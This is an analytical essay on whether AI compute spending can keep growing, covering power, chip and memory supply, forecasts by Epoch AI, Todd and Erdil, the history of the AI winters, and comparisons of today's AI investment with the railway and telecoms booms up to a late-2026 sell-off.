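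*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts those four companies' planned spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. If spending starts at $730 billion and grows by 70% a year, it would reach $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $6.1 trillion in 2030. If cash flow also starts at $730 billion but grows by 23% a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion in 2030, and the companies would have to find the other $4.4 trillion elsewhere that year. By 2034 they would be spending $51 trillion, which is more than the size of the whole American economy that year if it is worth about $32 trillion now and grows by 5% a year.

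Financial analysts don't expect anything like this. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that the largest cloud companies will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year until 2030. Because chips keep getting cheaper, growth in purchases of new compute would slow rather than stall, to about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

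Growth in AI spending must eventually slow to the growth rate of the economy, though AI could raise that limit by making the economy grow much faster.

### Power, chips, memory and data

By January 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calculated in 2025 that even if chip sales stayed level, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take 40% and require a great many new power plants.

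The chip analyst Dylan Patel is much less worried. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of an interview with him, he argues that the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas turbines, reopened nuclear plants and grid upgrades. Developers can also build abroad. OpenAI has a site under construction in the United Arab Emirates that should hold the equivalent of 2 million H100s by 2028. Power looks more likely to delay projects and raise their cost than to stop growth.

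Chip factories are harder to add. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. Todd wrote that its most advanced factories were still mostly making chips for phones. By switching them over, it could comfortably produce five times as many AI chips, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. Switching has helped AI grow much faster than the chip industry, but TSMC can do it only once. A fivefold increase in chips would sustain 2.5-fold annual growth for less than two years if chips didn't improve, and for somewhat longer because each new chip does more.

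Supply has kept up so far. TSMC made one to two million H100s in all of 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Without enough of this memory, extra processors sit idle. Patel expects an "enormous incoming memory crunch" and thinks that memory and processors will limit AI by 2030, ahead of power. This summary of his view is thin evidence, but the concern is reasonable because memory makers need new factories too.

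Training data was once the most worrying limit. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, in a stage called pre-training, and good text is running short. Todd cites an analysis that found enough text for the training runs expected by 2028. Reasoning models can also produce some of their own data. For example, a developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on those. Checking the answers stops the model from learning its own mistakes. This method works well in mathematics and programming, but much less well in fields such as business strategy, where it is harder to say what a right answer is.

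### Longer projects, slower growth

Epoch AI argues that compute will grow more slowly even if nothing goes wrong. The argument starts with investors. The returns on a far larger model are uncertain and the cost is enormous, so they won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to go further. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger projects take longer to build:

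| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | its own chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

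Epoch AI estimates that projects take about a year longer with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the first tenfold increase takes two years, so compute grows 3.2-fold a year. If the next takes three years, growth falls to about 2.2-fold a year, and if the one after takes four, to 1.8-fold. The annual growth factor would nearly halve even if no investor pulled out and every project succeeded. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer projects to delay this until around 2035.

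Investors have been less patient than the argument assumes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's plans imply its data-centre capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027, compared with threefold from 2023 to 2025. Developers can also build faster when they are in a hurry. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years would have been typical.

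But there are early signs of the expected delays. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. If the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would have the computing power of about 5 million H100s by January 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest by then to be Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million. A fast builder could still finish a larger one by then, so this is only a hint of a slowdown. Epoch AI also says that building times may lengthen only half as fast as it expects.

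### Until 2030, and after

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach that size in spring 2029.

The data centres leave less margin. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, of which a training run gets perhaps 30%. Finishing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would therefore take about 77 million H100s, or some twenty Hyperions. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months from Colossus 2, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, it would be big enough in early 2030. Developers could get there sooner by using several sites at once or less precise arithmetic. The 2024 estimate still looks possible, but only if there are no delays. Epoch AI still says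 that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, similarly predicts models with 100 to 400 times the compute of today's best by 2029–2031, and then a plateau as funding levels off.

Todd expects limits like these to slow growth in compute between 2028 and 2032. The largest companies can afford a $10 billion training run, but the next tenfold increase would cost as much as the Apollo programme, and the one after that would cost trillions. The number of AI researchers can't keep doubling every one to three years either, because the supply of talented people will run out. Progress will then slow, he argues, unless AI is by that point good enough to pay for its own growth and do much of the research. He calculates that if compute and algorithms together improved by only 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4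 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5.

If anything, his forecasts have so far been too cautious. He extrapolated METR's trend to six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview far exceeded that in the spring.

Advanced AI could still arrive after 2030, even if progress slows. If compute has been growing threefold a year and then stops growing, the world does about as much computing in the next year alone as in all of history before it, so researchers could still run a vast number of experiments. Progress would slow as Todd expects if it needs ever larger models, but a decade of flat compute might still be very productive if the missing piece is an idea that someone could find by trying many things.

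### Erdil's slower forecast, and what replaced bigger models

Erdil thinks the slowdown will come sooner and matter more. In 2025 his median estimate was that AI would be able to do all the work people can do remotely in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He starts from revenue because it is harder to argue about than intelligence. People around the world earn perhaps $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

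Erdil doesn't expect Nvidia's revenue to keep growing at that pace. Since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. He settled on a path between constant percentage growth and constant quarterly increases, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He also doubts that AI researchers could speed up progress by improving software alone, since they would still need compute for experiments. He expects AI workers to need about as much computing as a human brain does, and he doesn't expect the world's chips to supply enough for them to do everyone's work until the 2040s.

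Since then growth has sped up. According to Vanguard, the largest cloud companies' capital spending rose by 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. This is spending by Nvidia's customers rather than revenue from AI, so it would look just as strong in a bubble. Still, Erdil's argument depends on the growth rate falling as the industry gets bigger, and it has risen for two years.

People who extrapolate the trends also reply that when one way of improving models stops being worthwhile, developers find another. By 2024, larger pre-training runs seemed to bring smaller gains. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would also have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and the company needed those GPUs for its users and experiments. OpenAI instead put more compute into training models to reason. GPT-5 used less training compute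 than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI explains, and scored higher. Over the same period, the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index more than doubled.

This is good evidence that progress can continue when one method reaches its limit, but weaker evidence that the next limit will be overcome too. Reasoning training could grow very fast because it started so small. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, probably spent about $1 million on the compute for that stage of its R1 model, so spending could grow a thousandfold before reaching $1 billion. Once reasoning training takes up a large share of a developer's compute, it can grow no faster than the total. Changing methods also doesn't end a shortage of power or chips, though it can make each chip more useful. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

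A break in any of these trends would come with little warning. Erdil notes that internet companies' revenue doubled every year from 1990 to 2000, and has doubled at most twice since then after inflation. A forecaster in 1999 would have seen almost perfect exponential growth, with no sign in the curve that it was about to end. The amount of compute in use could also keep rising for a year or more after companies stopped ordering new data centres, because a very large one takes about two years to build.

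## What the AI winters did to the field

By the usual account, there have been two AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes the history of American AI as a series of booms, each followed by a bust. The winters are the closest thing to a direct test of what happens to the capacity to build AI when funding disappears. But the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that the first one never happened.

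### Promises to governments, 1954–1974

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a machine that translated Russian into English, and newspapers reported it as a breakthrough. It translated 49 chosen sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. The American government wanted to read Soviet documents and paid for further work, but by 1964 its scientific advisers were worried about the lack of progress. They set up a committee, ALPAC, which concluded in 1966 that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The government had spent about $20 million, and American funding for machine translation largely stopped. IBM returned to the problem with statistical methods in the late 1980s.

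Neural networks had their own setback. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron with money from the US military. It had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights, which grew stronger or weaker as the machine learned to recognise images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what a machine with only one layer of weights can't learn. For example, it can't learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two lights is on. It adds the weights of the lights that are on and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold. The threshold can't be negative, or the machine would answer yes when both lights are off. Each light's weight must pass the threshold by itself, so the two together also pass it, and the machine wrongly answers yes when both lights are on. A second layer of weights solves the problem, but nobody then knew a good way to train one. Money for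 neural networks was hard to find until the mid-1980s.

The promises for the rest of AI were larger. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". By 1973 Britain's Science Research Council had lost patience with Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. According to Haigh, the council commissioned a report from the mathematician James Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing its funding. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of research on the brain, but opposed joining them in a general science of machine intelligence.

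His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step has to examine 10 billion sequences to look ten steps ahead, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a real one. British AI research shrank to a few universities, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983.

In the United States, most AI funding came from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any commitment to produce something specific. By 1973 Congress had barred the agency, now called DARPA, from funding research without a direct military use, because legislators were worried during the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities. DARPA was also unhappy with the results. It had hoped for a system that pilots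 could talk to, but the one built at Carnegie Mellon University understood words only in a particular order. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract there.

### A winter for whom?

Haigh argues that the field as a whole didn't shrink, though he doesn't dispute these cuts. The ACM's special interest group on AI, SIGART, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 23% a year during the supposed depths of the winter, compared with about 19% a year before it. The ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also growing faster than the rest of computer science.

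He thinks the story of a winter comes from the few laboratories that ARPA had funded generously, whose researchers and graduates later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, many other universities were starting to teach AI, and publishers brought out the first textbooks.

Membership of a society is a weak measure of capacity, because a student who has lost a research grant can still pay the subscription, but the membership figures do make a general collapse hard to believe. The first winter severely hurt a few laboratories and stalled American machine translation and neural networks for a long time, while the rest of the field grew.

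### The expert-systems boom and its end

The second boom was about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into exact parts lists. It began with 480 rules. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

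Governments also funded AI research. Japan set aside $850 million in 1981 for its Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce computers that could hold conversations, translate and reason. American researchers presented this as a threat, and in 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles. In 1986 the field's main American conference drew about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors, according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. It received 817 paper submissions, according to *AAAI 1986* (2023), an entry in the ConfIDent conference database.

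Some researchers were already nervous. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held at the same conference two years earlier. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case, which he didn't think likely, that some people were calling the "AI Winter". In that scenario, within five years the American and Japanese programmes would fail, the startups would go under, and researchers would rename their projects to get money.

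His colleague Roger Schank explained how it might come about. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely worked on AI. When the groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and the research money would stop. Schank told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant", though in later retellings the pessimism often spreads through the press.

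Others on the panel disagreed. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, thought customers would have no reason to turn against research if they got a useful program, even one less useful than they had hoped. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some of the companies to fail but thought government funding would hold or increase.

Ohlander's prediction proved wrong within about three years. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle project. Jack Schwarz, the new head of its computing office, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply, and the agency shifted its focus to high-performance computing. Schank predicted the outcome correctly, but Haigh's account doesn't show that complaints from business caused it. DARPA's own projects had also disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. Japan ended its Fifth Generation project in 1992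 without reaching its main goals.

The hardware companies were the first to fail. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, and several firms sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. Sun, Apollo and other makers of general-purpose workstations had far more customers, and their machines improved faster. By 1987 a buyer could run Lisp just as well on a cheaper computer, and the market for specialized Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared in roughly a year.

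Expert systems declined more slowly. Companies that had bought them to replace experts had to hire new experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million. DEC could easily justify that against savings of $40 million, but few other companies saved that much.

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that the programs were unreliable near the limits of their knowledge bases and often handled only a small part of a job. Even a perfect diagnosis program would save a doctor little time, because diagnosis is a small part of what doctors do. He names four leading companies that sold tools and services for expert systems. None exists today, but all four lasted at least a decade after the crash. The first to disappear was Carnegie Group, which a British firm bought in 1998.

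### What fell after 1987, and what did not

Haigh does not doubt the second winter, which he calls a two-decade slump. The table lists what the field lost and what survived. Most of the entries come from Haigh's columns, including *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, and the count of applications comes from Senator.

| | What shrank | What lasted or grew |
|---|---|---|
| Money | DARPA's AI programme, university grants, funding for startups | AI funding in South Korea |
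| People | Attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. There were fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. | Established AI professors mostly stayed, and so did their courses |
| Products | Applications in actual use, as presented at a yearly conference for them: 30 in 1989, 18 in 1996 | Rule-based software under new names, such as "business logic" |
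| Machines | Lisp machines | General-purpose computers. At the pace of Moore's law, transistors per chip rose about 64-fold from 1987 to 1999. |
| Reputation | No Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for AI from 1995 to 2010. By 2010 books in English mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. | "Machine learning" and "pattern recognition", which did not carry the stigma |

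Counts of anything called AI exaggerate what the field lost, because some of the fall was only a change of label. Researchers who worked on neural networks often avoided the term AI, and in 1987, the year Lisp machines failed commercially, they started their own conference, Neural Information Processing Systems. By the 2010s it was much larger than the old AI conference.

Technical progress continued through the slump. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with more than one layer, a method Rosenblatt's machine had lacked. Their method, backpropagation, starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. Such a network looks for the same small patterns everywhere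 in an image. By 1996 commercial machines were using a version of the technology to read cheques. In 1992 IBM's TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon at close to the level of the best humans by playing against itself. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

Faster computers did a lot to make speech recognition practical. In 1984 an IBM system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s people could buy software that used the same basic approach to transcribe continuous speech on a home computer.

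Funding and attendance fell during the second winter, but the ability to build AI did not go backwards overall. Researchers in 1999 could build nearly everything that researchers in 1986 could, and a good deal more. The exceptions were Lisp machines and perhaps the craft of interviewing experts. There was little reason to want a new Lisp machine in 1999, but anyone who did would probably have had to put together a design team from scratch.

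Researchers could also forget ideas that were still in print. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and its main rival didn't mention them. In 1994, the professor in charge of AI at the University of Manchester described them as the field's most recent success, more than thirty years after Rosenblatt built his machine. Haigh, who was a student when he interviewed the professor, writes that he also thought of them as new. The idea had survived largely in other departments, such as engineering and psychology.

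Nobody knows how much earlier modern AI would have arrived without the winters. The second winter probably delayed neural networks very little, because the breakthrough of 2012, an image-recognition program called AlexNet, needed cheap graphics chips and a large collection of images, and more AI grants in 1990 would not have produced either much sooner. The abandonment of neural networks after 1969 may have caused a longer delay, because the field then lacked a training method. But Haigh also thinks that the loss of faith in the old approaches after 1987 made room for new ones, including methods based on probability.

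### Hanson's prediction of 2016

By 2016 neural networks had set off another boom. Robin Hanson argued in *This AI boom will also bust* that it would end like the others. He compared advances in AI to inventions that improve pipes. Most of the value of pipes is in the many small ones, he wrote, so an invention that makes every kind of pipe cheaper is worth a great deal. An invention that improves only the largest pipes allows dramatic demonstrations but adds much less total value.

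Hanson put deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in the second group. It needed a lot of data and skilled staff, and most companies had small, messy problems. He quoted an expert who said that most firms asking for advanced AI really needed linear regression, a simple, very old statistical method, on cleaned-up data. He also proposed a test based on Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. If deep learning were about to automate jobs on that scale, companies should already be earning large new revenues from it in many fields. Instead, he heard that most attempts to use it created less value than the older methods. He concluded that the technology could not remake the world economy in two decades, and that to the extent the boom depended on such hopes, it "must soon bust".

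The AI boom did not soon end in a bust. Senator cites an estimate that companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, and spending on data centres was still rising in late 2026, when AI shares fell.

Hanson's description of deep learning was reasonable for 2016, when a company that wanted to use it usually had to collect its own data and train its own model. With large language models, a developer trains one model at enormous cost, and a small business can then use it for a small job without its own data or specialists. In his analogy, someone built one very large pipe and connected millions of small ones to it. A comment under *this ai boom will also bust* on the forum LessWrong had raised nearly this possibility, asking whether more general systems that needed less data would replace those of the time before any bust came.

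Part of Hanson's argument could still prove right. Computers have not taken over anything like half of all jobs, and his two decades run until 2036. Senator also cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing, which resembles what Hanson was hearing in 2016. But a few successes could be worth more than all the failures cost. And if a bust comes because data centres cost too much, it won't show that Hanson was right that the technology is useful only for rare, large problems.

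### The field's position then and now

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also said that the boom looked no different from earlier ones from the outside. By 2026 it was much larger, and the money came from different sources. Commercial investment in AI was an estimated $1 billion or so in 1985. The 2024 figure is about 250 times that, or roughly 85 times after inflation.

Haigh gives three reasons why government agencies could do so much damage to early AI. A handful of laboratories did most of the work, they depended on expensive computers, and they had no products that might attract other sponsors. The third has clearly changed. Senator reports that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one purpose, and the largest developers belong to or sell to companies with huge revenues. No single official could now do what Schwarz did in 1987. The other two reasons apply at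 least as strongly as before, since a few companies hold most of the compute and the computers cost billions. The people who could cut off the money are now mostly executives, shareholders and lenders.

Language models learn from existing text, so they also avoid the main cause of expert systems' failure, the need to interview specialists and write down thousands of rules. That text contains errors, as Senator points out. Companies also still have to fit the models into their other software, which was hard with expert systems too.

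In other ways the field is more exposed to a crash than it was in 1987. Professors kept their jobs through the second winter because universities still needed them to teach. Since then, Senator notes, many researchers have moved to companies, which have the computers that large models require. Those companies could dismiss them after a crash.

Research has also concentrated very quickly on one approach, large language models. The number of papers at the main American AI conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. If that approach reached a limit, the field would need people who had kept working on alternatives, as neural-network researchers did in the 1980s.

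Chips are perhaps the most important difference. AI accounted for so little of the demand for computers in the 1990s that its troubles had no effect on their progress. Businesses and households kept buying faster machines, and AI researchers benefited. AI developers are now among the chip industry's most important customers, so a deep cut in their spending would reduce the money for developing the next generation of chips.

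## Railways, fibre and AI data centres as investment booms

British railway companies made deep cuts in spending on their new technology in the late 1840s, as did American telecoms and internet companies after 2000. Many investors lost money both times, yet within ten years trains and cables were carrying far more than at the peak of the boom. AI may not recover as easily, because its most expensive equipment has a much shorter life than tracks or cables.

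### The Railway Mania

Britain's first main railway lines paid good dividends, and by 1844, with interest rates low, investors wanted more. A new company needed an Act of Parliament to build a line. It sold its shares for a small deposit, and shareholders paid the rest in instalments as construction went on.

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and had dropped by around two thirds by 1850. But construction spending kept rising until 1847, because shareholders still owed their instalments. It reached about 7% of Britain's GDP (the value of everything the country produced in a year), then fell steeply. About a quarter of a million men were building railways in 1847 and only about 60,000 in 1850.

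Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of bubbles, argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that railway investors could have foreseen their losses because they had reliable figures for what existing lines earned. In an invented example, 2,000 miles of railway earn £3,000 a mile, or £6 million in all. If companies build another 4,000 miles and expect the same income per mile, customers must spend £18 million in total to meet that expectation. If they spend only £12 million, twice as much as before, income falls to £2,000 a mile and the shares are worth far less than investors paid. Odlyzko thinks excitement about the technology, which promoters encouraged, led investors to ignore such calculations until the new lines opened.

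He has also written about a railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still rewarded the investors who held on. So speculation alone doesn't mean a boom will fail.

Companies built only about two-thirds of the lines Parliament had authorised, but the network still grew from roughly 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850, and passenger journeys more than doubled. Dividends were disappointing, but the companies had no reason to stop running trains because fares still covered operating costs. Railway builders kept their skills by working abroad. The contractor Thomas Brassey, for example, went on to build much of Canada's Grand Trunk Railway in the 1850s.

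### Telecoms and dot-coms

American telecoms companies spent roughly $500 billion on their networks in the late 1990s, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). Spread over five years, that would be about 1% of American GDP a year, a much smaller share than went to the railways.

Many of them believed a claim from the telecoms company WorldCom that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the available data in 1998 and found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

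By 2002 the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index had fallen by almost 80%. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other telecoms companies collapsed, and the industry roughly halved its investment between 2000 and 2003. In 2001 only a low single-digit percentage of the fibre in America was in use. One reason was that companies had laid many spare strands, because digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to a cable. New equipment could also send more data down each strand. The spare fibre lay unused until there was enough traffic to need it, and much of it carries internet traffic today.

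The skills behind the fibre boom lasted less well than the fibre itself. Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, cut its staff from about 95,000 to about 35,000 in a few years and went bankrupt in 2009. Its American rival Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. These changes left North America without a large maker of mobile-network equipment. The region's capacity went backwards, but the world as a whole lost little because Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei could make the same equipment.

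### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

The economist Carlota Perez developed a general theory from cases like these in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). In her account, a technological revolution begins with a period of installation, when investors chase quick gains and pay for far more railways or cables than anyone needs yet. A crash follows, and then a period of deployment, when companies use the infrastructure throughout the economy and earn steadier profits. She argues that the crash helps by taking control away from speculators and leaving the new owners with cheap equipment.

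William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, calls such episodes "productive bubbles". Nobody can calculate the returns on a truly new technology in advance, so speculators fund it when cautious investors won't. Janeway notes in a 2025 essay that the companies that built the foundations went bust, but "no one tore up the railroad tracks". DeLong quotes the essay at length in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*.

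The economist Brad DeLong thinks this is very good as far as it goes but greatly oversimplified for AI. One complication he lists is that near-monopolies are investing enormous sums to defend what they already have. These companies might keep building even at a loss, which railway shareholders had no reason to do.

The theory also fits poorly with booms whose product became obsolete. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) gives the example of American canals, which railways made redundant within decades, and suggests that the same could happen to large language models. A boom can also build a useful network wastefully. The historian Mark Casson has estimated that a well-planned British railway system could have provided much the same service with about a third less track.

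Perez and Janeway are right about rails and fibre, but their argument holds only if the equipment is still usable when demand catches up. Demand for fibre took about a decade to do so, and after a similar wait many of today's AI chips would be near the end of their working lives.

### AI by the same measures

| | British railways | American telecoms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending as a share of GDP | about 7% (1847) | about 1% (late 1990s) | about 2.3% (2026, four companies) |
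| Fall in investment | about three quarters fewer builders by 1850 | roughly half by 2003 | none by early December 2026 |
| Fall in share prices | about two thirds | almost 80% (Nasdaq) | nearly half (Nvidia, by 20 November) |
| What the money bought | track, bridges, stations | fibre and network equipment | chips, buildings, power supply |

The AI percentage compares the $720 billion that Chang reports for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta with an American economy of about $32 trillion. The percentage is rough, because some of the spending is abroad or has nothing to do with AI, and other companies build data centres too. To match the railways' share of the economy, AI spending would have to reach $2.2 trillion a year.

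Spending is still rising. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds up the latest quarterly filings of those four companies and Oracle. They spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. The latest total was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending.

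Borrowing fills more and more of the gap. The big cloud companies issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times. In 2026 they had issued $279 billion by early December, out of more than $500 billion for AI companies as a whole, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Interest and lease payments stay the same if growth is slower than expected, so a company that borrowed expecting ever faster growth can get into trouble even if its sales are still rising.

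Some of the demand also depends on money from suppliers. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which uses its chips, and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on an Ohio data centre campus for OpenAI. It also owns part of CoreWeave and has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but no bank, hospital or retailer has yet paid for anything. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had the same problem in 2001 because they had lent to their customers.

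Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, also points to a fall in global AI funding from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third. The first figure is probably unusually high, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round around that time.

AI revenue is far below spending. Microsoft and Amazon, the only big cloud companies that disclose what they earn from AI, together have annual AI revenue of $60–70 billion and will invest around $400 billion in 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, because a company can earn back the cost of a data centre over several years. If the equipment lasts five years, $400 billion of it costs $80 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. But that covers only one year's purchases, and the companies plan to buy more the year after.

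### How OpenAI's revenue went from $70 billion to $50 billion

OpenAI buys so much computing that investors treat its sales as a measure of the whole industry. The usual figure is annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a year, so sales of $1 billion in one month become $12 billion. In late September 2026 several news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported, from documents investors had received, that it was close to $50 billion.

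The gap comes mostly from accounting. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that if a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. According to Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026), a Brazilian summary of the Financial Times report, investors adjusted OpenAI's revenue figure upwards to $40 billion in August, and OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by more than 70%. A 70% increase gives $68 billion, the number CNBC had reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

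More worryingly, OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). This was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, so the outlook must have been a little over $60 billion. The Journal's unnamed sources mostly blame the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Reuters said in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify the account.

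Two flat months are not much evidence of a lasting stall. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had also missed its first-quarter target, but its revenue then rose by about 50% in the third quarter. However, the company has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it can wait for growth to return, but not for very long at that rate of spending.

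### The sell-off that began in October

Nvidia's market value reached a record $5.78 trillion on 6 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* (2026). By 20 November it had fallen by $2.75 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Lost $2.75 Trillion in 45 Days* (2026). The broader American stock market fell that day, and the S&P 500 finished more than 10% below its October high, according to Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash*.

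Not all of Nvidia's loss reflects doubts about AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, and the company rehired him less than two weeks later. However, the shares were already falling as investors worried about rising interest rates and the midterm election results, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia On Track For Longest Weekly Losing Streak Since 2012*. About half of the loss came before he left. Chip shares in general fell 27% from early October to mid-November, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* (2026).

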